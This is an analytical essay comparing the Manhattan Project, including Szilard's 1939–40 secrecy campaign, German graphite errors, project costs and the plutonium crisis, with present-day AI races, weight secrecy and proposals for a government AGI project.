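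They could still be wrong about what the Chinese government intends. A good model from a Chinese company shows what that company can build, but it does not show that Beijing has a crash programme for superintelligence, just as German purchases of heavy water did not show that Berlin had one for the bomb. The "Manhattan Project-like program" that the U.S.-China commission recommended to Congress would make most sense as an answer to a Chinese crash programme, and public models are weak evidence of one. Public models are much better evidence of capability than the Allies had, however. The Bulletin article reports AI researcher Missy Cummings's warning that a country can easily fake progress in AI, but that is harder with a model that others can download and test. The main uncertainty is about models that developers on either side have not released.

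The defence of the 1940 scientists applies less well to AI. Britain was at war with Germany when Frisch and Peierls wrote, so it could not ask for assurances or send inspectors and had to plan for the worst. The United States and China are at peace and can at least try to negotiate and verify. Frisch and Peierls also assumed that the only answer to a German bomb was a bomb of one's own, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to respond to a rival's bid for superintelligence by sabotaging it. Frisch and Peierls thought that a country that waited for proof would be too late. In AI, the country behind has so far stayed within months of the leader, which makes waiting look less risky than it did in 1940. Supporters of a race can reply that with superintelligence a lead of a few months might be decisive. If they are right, the 1940 argument applies again, to China as much as to the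 United States.

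## The scientists who withheld fission research, 1939–1940

In April 1939, after a paper from Paris appeared, letters from Göttingen and Hamburg alerted the German government to uranium. Leo Szilard had spent two months trying to keep results like those in the paper out of print. He wanted laboratories in friendly countries to share the results and keep working, and he pressed the American government to pay for faster progress. People who think researchers can slow a dangerous technology by agreeing not to publish often cite his campaign, but he wanted to hide the results only from Germany.

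### The secret patent

Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, the year he fled Germany and more than five years before anyone discovered fission. He applied for a patent in Britain in 1934 and persuaded the government to keep it secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he warned officials of a small chance that someone could build explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. The Patent Office published the patent only in September 1949 (according to Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy), after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

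The patent described what would happen if a neutron could make an atom release more neutrons, but Szilard knew of no atom that did this. In Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein says that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. He wanted British officials to examine the idea and pay for research, but they did not. In 1935 Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Some suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. In December 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He reversed the request a few weeks later, after he heard about fission.

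### The appeal to Paris

In January 1939 nobody had yet shown that fission releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to agree in advance to keep such a result secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the companion website to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Fermi then put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent, and his colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if people might die of it.

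On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was the most likely to detect neutrons from fission first. He explained the danger and said that he might cable later to propose a halt to publication. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later. He said that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

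The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops entered what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for withholding the papers. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority view and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French note appeared, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would help show whether a chain reaction was possible.

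Szilard's friends then put together something close to an international agreement in about a week. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled the proposal to a friend in Joliot-Curie's group. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish priority, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it. A rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its results. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, also agreed to cooperate. About a dozen people had brought most of the relevant laboratories outside the dictatorships into the plan.

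Joliot-Curie refused. Weart, who had access to the French group's papers and recollections, gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues thought that a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees, and they expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany anyway. In their cable to New York, they instead argued that an American news service had already reported the Washington group's neutrons in February. This was a misunderstanding, because those neutrons emerge seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this the next day, and Joliot-Curie replied that he wanted to publish.

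George Pegram, who had the final say at Columbia, then released the American papers too. He later told Szilard that learning that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results had influenced his decision. That physicist had heard them from Szilard and promised to keep them secret.

Fermi and the French both believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to do the experiment, but Weart found that only their two groups were doing it. Mistakes about how far the secret had spread therefore affected the decisions in both Paris and New York.

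The French paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson warned the British government, and the German letters went out the same month. If the French had agreed, the pact would have needed to last only until September, when war brought censorship to France, Britain and Germany.

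### American self-censorship

The United States was neutral, and its physicists went on publishing. Roosevelt's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy, and at its meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard was already doing so. In February he had finished a paper that gave good reasons to think a reactor of uranium and graphite would work, and he had asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing it. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government. Einstein wrote a letter, which an intermediary sent to Roosevelt, saying that the paper would be published unless someone stopped it.

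In late May Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, asked Szilard whether to withhold a paper. Turner had predicted that a reactor would produce what physicists later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay. Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had made element 93, the step between uranium and plutonium. Weart says that they had not seen the connection with fission. Their letter drew protests from as far away as Britain.

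Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, by then chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, a body of scientists that advises the government. On his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and sent the rest only to a few people working on the subject. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit as France was collapsing that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no order from the government and eighteen months before the country entered the war. The letters in which Glenn Seaborg's team reported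 the discovery of plutonium did not appear in full until after the war, according to Inference, a review journal.

Scientists did manage to censor themselves, but it took a war, a single committee and a few cooperative editors. It is harder to establish whether this slowed Germany. The most useful clue to leak was the paper on element 93, which German physicists read in the summer of 1940. The German army's review of February 1942 praised plutonium as an explosive, but its technical chapters reported no work on it.

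### Graphite

Graphite is the usual evidence that the silence mattered. A reactor that runs on natural uranium has few neutrons to spare, so its moderator must absorb almost none. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the size of the target each nucleus presents to a passing neutron, measured in millibarns for carbon. Karl-Heinz Höcker, a theorist in the German project, calculated that a chain reaction was possible in graphite only if carbon's absorption cross section was below 7.8 millibarns.

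In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross section as 3.0 × 10⁻²⁷ cm². Szilard suggested not publishing the result. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram sided with Szilard, and the result went unpublished. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg got 7.5 × 10⁻²⁷ cm², which suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor. Germany gave up on graphite and depended on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

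Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, translated thirteen German documents, most of them wartime reports, and simulated Bothe's experiment on a computer. Bothe and Jensen had packed graphite bricks into a sphere and measured how far slow neutrons typically spread before something absorbed them. This distance, L, gives the absorption cross section:

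σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here N is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section, which measures how readily a nucleus deflects a neutron. A short L means strong absorption. Bothe measured an L of 36 centimetres, which gave an absorption cross section of 9.2 millibarns. To find how much of this came from impurities, he burned 3.6 kilograms of graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. If he was right, no amount of purification would help.

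Bothe made two errors. Like the Americans, he used a scattering figure about a fifth too low, which made the absorption look larger. The ash had also lost boron, because burning graphite turns some of its boron into gases that escape. Boron is a common impurity that absorbs neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as carbon does. Seven boron atoms per million carbon atoms add about 4 millibarns, more than carbon's own 3.2. Heisenberg later blamed air between Bothe's bricks, but Park and colleagues calculate that even 1 per cent of air would have more than doubled the absorption.

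Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found the boron within three months. His April 1941 report put it at between 2 and 10 atoms per million, and he calculated that 9 would explain the whole gap between Bothe's figure and Heisenberg's theoretical value of 3. He also suggested that boron had escaped when Bothe burned the sample. The army passed reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of this one directly, though the army's reviewers did. They wrote in February 1942 that carbon's true figure was probably smaller than Bothe's but that purer carbon was "practically impossible" to produce, and they rejected graphite.

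American graphite was purer, though not by much at first:

| Graphite | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon, early grade | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer, from Pennsylvania coke | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, for the first reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

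The Americans faced the same puzzle as Bothe. In the first days of January 1941, Fermi burned a graphite sample and found less than half the absorption that a National Carbon physicist had predicted from its boron content. Szilard guessed that boron had escaped as gas. The physicist doubted this, and National Carbon declined to look for a way to make boron-free graphite.

The solution was low-boron coke from an oil refinery. Coke is the solid carbon left when refiners heat oil, and manufacturers bake it into graphite. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited the Speer Carbon Company in Pennsylvania, which had discovered that coke from the nearby Kendall refinery contained unusually little boron. With the highest wartime priority, National Carbon then produced about 250 tons of graphite for Fermi's reactor. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940.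 After that it increasingly used worse coke made from coal, which the German steel industry also needed.

A published American figure would have suggested to Bothe that his sample was at fault. That might have saved the Germans the months until Hanle reported, but it would not have given them better coke. Fermi's figure was also partly luck. Park and colleagues find that errors in his method almost certainly produced it, because the graphite he tested absorbed more than the figure indicated. In 1942 a German physics journal mistakenly printed 3 millibarns as Bothe's own result, and the German project stayed with heavy water.

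Some evidence points the other way. In 1947 a former Siemens factory director told Heisenberg that the company could have made purer graphite for research at any time if anyone had asked. Heisenberg agreed that this was probably true and blamed the authorities. Park and colleagues think the director may have had in mind hotter furnaces, which drive out most impurities but not boron. A former student of Bothe's also showed in 1980 that a reactor could have run on the Siemens graphite, though it would have been impractically large. Germany made so little uranium metal that it would have struggled to fuel any graphite reactor.

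Withholding the figure may well have delayed Germany somewhat, but Germany chose heavy water because of its own measurement, and given its shortage of good coke, the choice was not a blunder. The silence may also have misled allies. Weart notes that the British, like the French refugees who had joined them, thought carbon an unlikely moderator, and that Fermi's result could have changed their minds.

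### What the silence told the Soviet Union

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck. In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant, he looked through foreign journals for articles on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. According to Linda Hall Library, he concluded that both sides must be working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one.

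It is not clear how much the letter achieved, because Stalin's government also had spies. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. But Flerov's inference was correct, and he drew it from library journals alone. According to the Nuclear Museum, he was at the first Soviet test in 1949.

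Open publication had prompted the same advice. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) told the defence commissar that a chain reaction was possible, based on recent papers that had mostly appeared abroad. The Soviet Union thus learned the basic science from papers Western physicists published before mid-1940, and got a hint of the weapons programme when they stopped publishing. A sudden stop is most revealing to experts who have been reading the literature, as a rival's experts usually have.

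### Szilard as a case of early action

In 2015 Katja Grace examined whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and successfully reducing the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, commissioned the study to look for lessons about AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. Szilard made several important predictions that came true. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His efforts to stop publication were more successful, and on balance they probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. The actual difference may have been small, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

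This is a fair verdict on what Szilard could have known. Graphite was the best candidate for an actual delay, and Park and colleagues have since weakened that case. The summary goes too far in the other direction when it blames Joliot-Curie's paper for starting several powers' weapons programmes. Germany began only a research project in 1939, and the British effort that led to the bomb began with Frisch and Peierls a year later.

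Wellerstein argues that Szilard's secrecy campaign mattered more than either his patent or the Einstein letter because of what it led to. Breit's voluntary review gradually became the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The scientists who set up the review thought it would be temporary, but nuclear secrecy became permanent.

### Withholding AI research and model weights

"Lock Down the Labs", part of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, opens with Szilard and Teller trying to persuade Bohr to keep fission results secret. Aschenbrenner argues that American laboratories are handing the secrets of human-level AI to China "on a silver platter". Like Szilard, he wants to keep knowledge from a rival while his own side continues. This history gives less support to slowing AI as a whole, because Szilard's withheld paper went to Roosevelt's advisers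 as a reason to spend more on fission, and nothing his group held back slowed the American programme.

Even as a precedent for keeping research from a rival, the episode comes from a much smaller field than AI. In 1939 two laboratories were doing the decisive experiment, about a dozen people negotiated the pact, and one refusal ended it. In 1940 Breit could cover the United States by writing to a few editors. Several companies in the United States and several in China now train leading models, and thousands of researchers can post papers online without asking an editor. The war also changed the minds of scientists like Lawrence, and the United States and China are not at war.

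Publishing a method differs from releasing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. A method is like the number of neutrons per fission, because everyone has it once one group publishes it, and other groups can find it independently. Weights are more like the graphite in Fermi's reactor, because a competitor who knows how to make them still needs an expensive industrial process. Germany understood the problem of boron in its graphite by 1942 but still could not make the material it needed, which suggests that withholding weights would delay a rival more than withholding papers would. But weights are much easier to steal than 250 tons of graphite, because they are a file that a thief might copy in hours.

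The leading American AI companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, while Chinese companies have published the weights of models that some American firms now use. The Chinese companies are in something like Joliot-Curie's position, with their own commercial reasons to publish, but their publishing does less damage than his did. His paper revealed the number that Columbia was withholding, whereas a Chinese release leaves the stronger American models private. By withholding weights, American companies therefore protect their lead, currently a matter of months, over the best published model.

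If AI companies stopped publishing their methods, a rival government would learn less from the silence than Flerov did, because the companies advertise their models and sell access to them. If they suddenly stopped announcing new models, Chinese researchers could draw the same conclusion he did. Withholding research also hurts allies, as the British found with graphite, and it would do the most harm with research on making AI safe, which helps only the developers who can read it.

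## What the crash programme was: money, organisation and starting point

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argues that the US government should take charge of building superintelligence, and predicts that it will do so by 2027 or 2028. Locking down the AI laboratories is part of his plan. He compares a government takeover with the wartime bomb project, and the U.S.-China commission made the same comparison that year. The comparison holds only if what let the army succeed in 1945 would also work for AI.

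### Where the money went

The project formally began in August 1942, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), and had cost 1.89 billion dollars by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks this total down by site, using the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that took over from the army. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the same history to separate spending on "plant", which probably means construction and large one-off purchases, from daily running costs.

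| | Cost to the end of 1945 (millions of dollars) | Share of total | Part that went on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| Oak Ridge: electromagnetic separation | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| Oak Ridge: thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| Oak Ridge: laboratory, utilities and headquarters | 183 | 10% | 62% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium, graphite and other raw materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
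| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made bomb material, accounted for 84 per cent of the spending. Los Alamos, where most books and films about the bomb are set, cost less than the raw materials. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of research. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". When Niels Bohr saw Los Alamos, he reportedly reminded Edward Teller of his own prediction that nobody could make a bomb without "turning the whole country into a factory".

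The workforce was also mostly industrial. Of the 125,000 people working at the peak, at most a couple of thousand were at Los Alamos and its outposts, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Turnover among construction crews at Hanford averaged 20 per cent a month, and three workers quit for every one fired. Assuming a steady rate of replacement, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Private contractors employed most of them. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

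Spending peaked in 1944 at 939 million dollars. The project then took about 0.4 per cent of American output and 1 per cent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The first estimate had been about 148 million dollars for 1942 to 1944, and actual spending in those years was almost nine times as much. An overrun like that would normally bring hearings, but in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding, and the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress who asked questions or wanted to visit.

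### Betting on several methods at once

In 1942 nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work on an industrial scale, so the project paid for several. Groves wrote in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects* (2025), that practical considerations narrowed the ways of separating uranium-235 to two. The electromagnetic plant gave uranium atoms an electric charge and sent them through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 followed a slightly tighter curve and landed in a separate collector. The gaseous diffusion plant pumped a uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes. Lighter molecules get through only slightly more often, so the plant repeated the step thousands of times.

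Both methods required materials that were also in demand elsewhere in the war effort. The electromagnetic plant needed enormous magnets, and copper was so scarce that the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to make their coils.

In 1944 the project added a third separation plant, which used thermal diffusion. Harteck had tried this method with a gas in Hamburg and failed, but the Americans used a liquid. The thermal plant could enrich uranium only slightly. The project eventually ran the three plants in series, with the thermal plant feeding the gaseous diffusion plant, which fed the electromagnetic one. None of the three alone could have produced enough uranium-235 for a bomb by August 1945.

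The project also pursued plutonium, a different bomb material, and built a backup for that route. It spent 27 million dollars on heavy water plants in case graphite proved a bad moderator for the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project hardly used the heavy water during the war. The plants cost several times as much as the whole German uranium project.

### The plutonium crisis of 1944

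Los Alamos at first planned to use a gun design for both bomb materials. It based its plan for plutonium on tiny samples from particle accelerators. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group tested plutonium from an experimental reactor at Oak Ridge and found that its nuclei split spontaneously five times as often as expected, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

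The cause was plutonium-240. Ordinary bomb plutonium is plutonium-239, but in a reactor some of its nuclei absorb another neutron without splitting and become plutonium-240, which often splits by itself and releases neutrons. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up. With that many stray neutrons, a gun-type bomb would have blown itself apart with a feeble explosion. Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240 because it is the same element as plutonium-239, and separating them by weight would have required another set of plants like those at Oak Ridge.

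On 17 July 1944 the project abandoned the gun design for a plutonium bomb. Employment had peaked the month before, and the Hanford reactors were close to completion. If Los Alamos could not find another design, most of what the project had spent at Hanford would contribute nothing to the war.

The alternatives were implosion and a gun that was orders of magnitude faster. In the spring of 1944, many of the ideas needed for an implosion bomb were still practically unknown, according to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021). Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion in relative obscurity because William Parsons, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, preferred guns. The mathematician John von Neumann had revived interest on a visit in late 1943. He suggested that a much faster and more symmetrical implosion would compress a small amount of plutonium enough to explode efficiently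 before stray neutrons could spoil it.

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within weeks. Robert Bacher's new division designed the bomb and ran implosion experiments. The chemist George Kistiakowsky took charge of the explosives, and his division shaped charges of fast and slow explosive so that the blast converged evenly on the plutonium. The team could practise on ordinary metals many times before it risked any plutonium.

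According to the Department of Energy's online history of the project, Groves gave General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, a new timetable on 7 August 1944. Groves promised a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and implosion bombs between April and June 1945 if the experiments went well. The Trinity test of the implosion bomb took place on 16 July 1945, and an American aircraft dropped the uranium bomb on 6 August. Groves could predict the result a year ahead to within a few weeks, even after a crisis that made half the programme look like a waste, and few managers of AI research would offer a forecast that precise.

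### What physicists knew when the army took over

Groves could do this partly because the goal had been clear from the start. Martin and Halina's 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* calls it a myth that the project was a triumph of nuclear physics. By 1942 physicists had about half a century of atomic and nuclear research to draw on, and the army's task was to turn it into a weapon. Physicists knew that enough uranium-235 in a small enough space would explode. They still had to work out how to get the material and how to bring it together fast enough, and everyone at the Trinity test could see whether they had succeeded.

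The essay understates how much physics the project still had to do. Fermi's reactor did not run until December 1942, and nobody knew how reactor-made plutonium behaved until Segrè measured it. In 1944 Robert Wilson, who led experimental physics at Los Alamos, thought some of the laboratory's basic fission measurements were "a disgrace". But these were gaps in the data that the physicists already had methods for filling, and none of the surprises changed what the project was trying to make.

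The Congressional Research Service compared three large federal efforts, and its figures suggest that a clear goal mattered more than total spending. The bomb cost 22 billion dollars in 2008 prices, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the moon, cost 98 billion. Each had one goal, and the government was the customer. Between 1974 and 2008 the government spent 118 billion dollars on energy technology, with results that most observers consider less successful. It wanted energy that was diverse, clean and commercially viable, and private buyers decided whether the products succeeded. Three cases can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the customer, especially since the energy money was spread over 35 years. Still, AI has many uses and millions of private customers, so in both respects it looks more like energy than like the bomb.

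### Could money buy AGI?

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask how anyone could tell that AGI was a "Manhattan Project" away. They argue that if the US government had put 40 per cent of national output into the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew about fission and so nobody could have said what to spend the money on. They say such a problem has a small "surface area", meaning that few people can usefully work on it at once. Discoveries enlarge the surface area by breaking the problem into parts that different teams can work on in parallel. Once the surface area is large enough, the field is on a "runway", where a huge sum of money could bring success within a few years.

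In 2020 they thought AI had most likely not reached this point. Their main evidence was that no AI laboratory had raised even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above ten billion. They reasoned that Silicon Valley would be paying for any convincing plan for AGI. They calculated that a project taking 0.4 per cent of American output, the share that both the bomb and Apollo took at their peaks, would cost about 80 billion dollars a year, which they considered effectively beyond the means of private companies.

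Private companies now spend far more than that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up four companies' forecasts of their capital spending for 2026. Amazon expects to spend 220 billion dollars, Google 195 to 205 billion, Microsoft 170 billion and Meta 135 to 145 billion. The total of 720 to 740 billion is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts five companies and puts the total at up to 828 billion.

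The American economy is roughly 32 trillion dollars, so the four companies' spending equals about 2.3 per cent of output, almost six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The comparison is rough, since some of the money goes abroad and some pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but adjusting for this would not close the gap. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent more than 210 billion dollars. At that rate they spend the cost of the entire Manhattan Project, in today's money, every two to three weeks. Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that such funding was probably possible only with a wealthy state's backing, and probably only in wartime. Private companies now spend on this scale in peacetime, so this objection to the analogy no longer holds.

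Levin and Maas list six signs that a field is ready for a crash programme. Applied to the bomb in 1942 and to AI now, they give roughly these answers:

| Sign | The bomb in 1942 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can list the remaining sub-problems | Yes, though the list missed plutonium-240 | For the next model, yes; for AGI, only in part |
| They know how results depend on inputs | Roughly, in kilograms of material per bomb | Well for a model's average error, poorly for its abilities |
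| Progress depends more on capital than on rare insight | Yes | Increasingly |
| Teams can try several approaches in parallel | Yes | Yes, and rival companies do |
| Tests give quick feedback | In the laboratory, but plants took years | Mostly, though large training runs take months |
| Those with inside knowledge act as if the goal is near | Yes | Yes, judging by their spending |

AI scores much better on this list than it did in 2020. The last sign is ambiguous, because companies would want many data centres to serve paying customers even if AGI were far away. Investors and governments can also be wrong. Levin and Maas give the example of the Pentagon's research agency, which spent about 100 million dollars a year between 1983 and 1993 on an attempt at something like AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it.

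If AI has reached the runway, though, the case for copying the Manhattan Project's budget is weaker. Levin and Maas assumed that only a state could afford the sprint, but matching the project's peak share of output would now cost the government about 130 billion dollars a year, well below what Amazon alone is spending.

### Private owners and public release

In the October 2026 newsletter *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) objects that AI belongs to private firms. He adds a colleague's remark that Washington could have wound down the bomb project without crashing the stock market, whereas trying to stop AI now might well cause a crash. The economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh has estimated for the Brookings Institution that spending on data centres and related infrastructure will reach 10.3 trillion dollars between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.6 per cent of output a year, according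 to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Tooze's *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026). The bomb project took 0.4 per cent of output at its peak.

Because AI companies depend on investors, their money is also less secure than Groves's was. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that at the end of October, fear that the companies were spending too much helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, by a trillion dollars. Investors could therefore slow AI development for reasons unrelated to safety or China. Congress did not know in 1944 what it was paying for, so it had little basis for losing confidence.

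Another difference is that AI companies sell access to their models, whereas the army was the only customer for Hanford's plutonium. Gibbons quotes two analysts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to releasing a powerful, general-purpose tool that anyone can use and improve. Investors pay for AI companies' data centres because they expect income from selling access to the models. A government project that kept its best models secret would lose much of that income, and taxpayers would have to replace it.

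A government would also find it harder to assemble the people. Martin and Halina point out that European refugees and a young generation of American physicists were already in the United States when the war began, and that the war brought nearly all the relevant experts into one effort. AI researchers, by contrast, work for rival companies that pay them very well. Poneman (2024), a former deputy energy secretary, argues more broadly in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that it is too late for governments to monopolise AI, because the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all private.

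Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. It too began with private companies, spread piecemeal and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The comparison fits how AI reaches its users well, but it fits the training of the largest models less well, which only a few companies can do, each with an enormous concentrated investment.

### The case for a government project

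None of this refutes Aschenbrenner, because he does not think the government needs to supply the money. He predicted in 2024 that total investment in AI could reach a trillion dollars a year by 2027, most of it private, and the 2026 figures make that look plausible. He expects the government to bring the companies together through something like the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The army also worked through private companies in the Manhattan Project. He also expects the government to move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site.

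His reasons are that no start-up should be in charge of superintelligence, that companies cannot protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that a government has a chain of command for decisions about weapons. He also expects AI to start improving itself very quickly, and thinks somebody with public authority must be able to slow the work at that point if it becomes dangerous. Katzke and Futerman set out the strategic case before arguing against it, which is that a coalition of democracies should reach superintelligence first so that authoritarian states cannot use it against them.

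The argument about authority is the best of these. A government that controlled the supply of advanced chips could order AI companies to stop, which no company can do to its competitors. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that a state project that monopolised computing power could amount to a ban on training the most capable models anywhere else. But it also warns that a careless or insecure project might harm national security more than leaving AI to the companies. A single project removes competition between American companies, and so one reason to cut corners, but it also leaves nobody outside who can check its work or refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that a government would use its authority to slow down, since Groves's task was to go faster.

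Merging the companies might also weaken the protection that comes from trying several methods at once. Groves funded rival methods because he could not tell which would succeed, and the plutonium crisis proved him right. Competing AI companies already provide some of this protection. A merged project could do so too, but only if its managers kept funding approaches they did not favour.

### What a government could copy

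The industrial part of the project would be easiest to copy. Groves put up factories before anyone had proved the designs, hired large companies to run them, and used the army's priority to get scarce materials. AI has similar shortages. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by 5 billion dollars because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. More money would not have solved that, but a government might do so by speeding up permits and power lines or by putting AI companies first in the queue for equipment, as the U.S.-China commission recommended. Other buyers would then wait longer, as the rest of the war effort did in the 1940s.

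The organisation of the research would be much harder to copy, because it depended on having one product and one test. Martin and Halina doubt that experts could agree on how to recognise AGI. Even if a system powerful enough to matter would be obvious, as supporters of a race can argue, the managers of a crash programme need to know long before such a system exists which problems remain and whether they are making progress.

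They would also need to know whether they controlled the system. The Trinity test showed in one morning that the implosion bomb worked, and the bomb could not behave differently in a test than in use. An AI system can do what its developers want in every test they think of and still behave badly in a situation they did not foresee, so no single test could show a government project that its work was finished.

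## The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

Years before the Trinity test, some of the project's physicists considered whether a bomb could set off nuclear reactions in the air that would spread around the world. Some writers on AI say the bomb's makers calculated the risk of destroying the world before they tested, and that AI companies should do the same. Others say the makers knew of the risk and took it anyway.

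### Teller's question and Bethe's answer

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered about eight physicists in Berkeley. They hoped that the heat of a fission bomb could make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse (join together) and release still more energy. In a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe said that Edward Teller then asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Bethe said that Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Arthur Compton, the head of the Metallurgical Laboratory. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the two men talked at Compton's holiday home on a Michigan lake, and Compton remembered agreeing that they needed more experiments.

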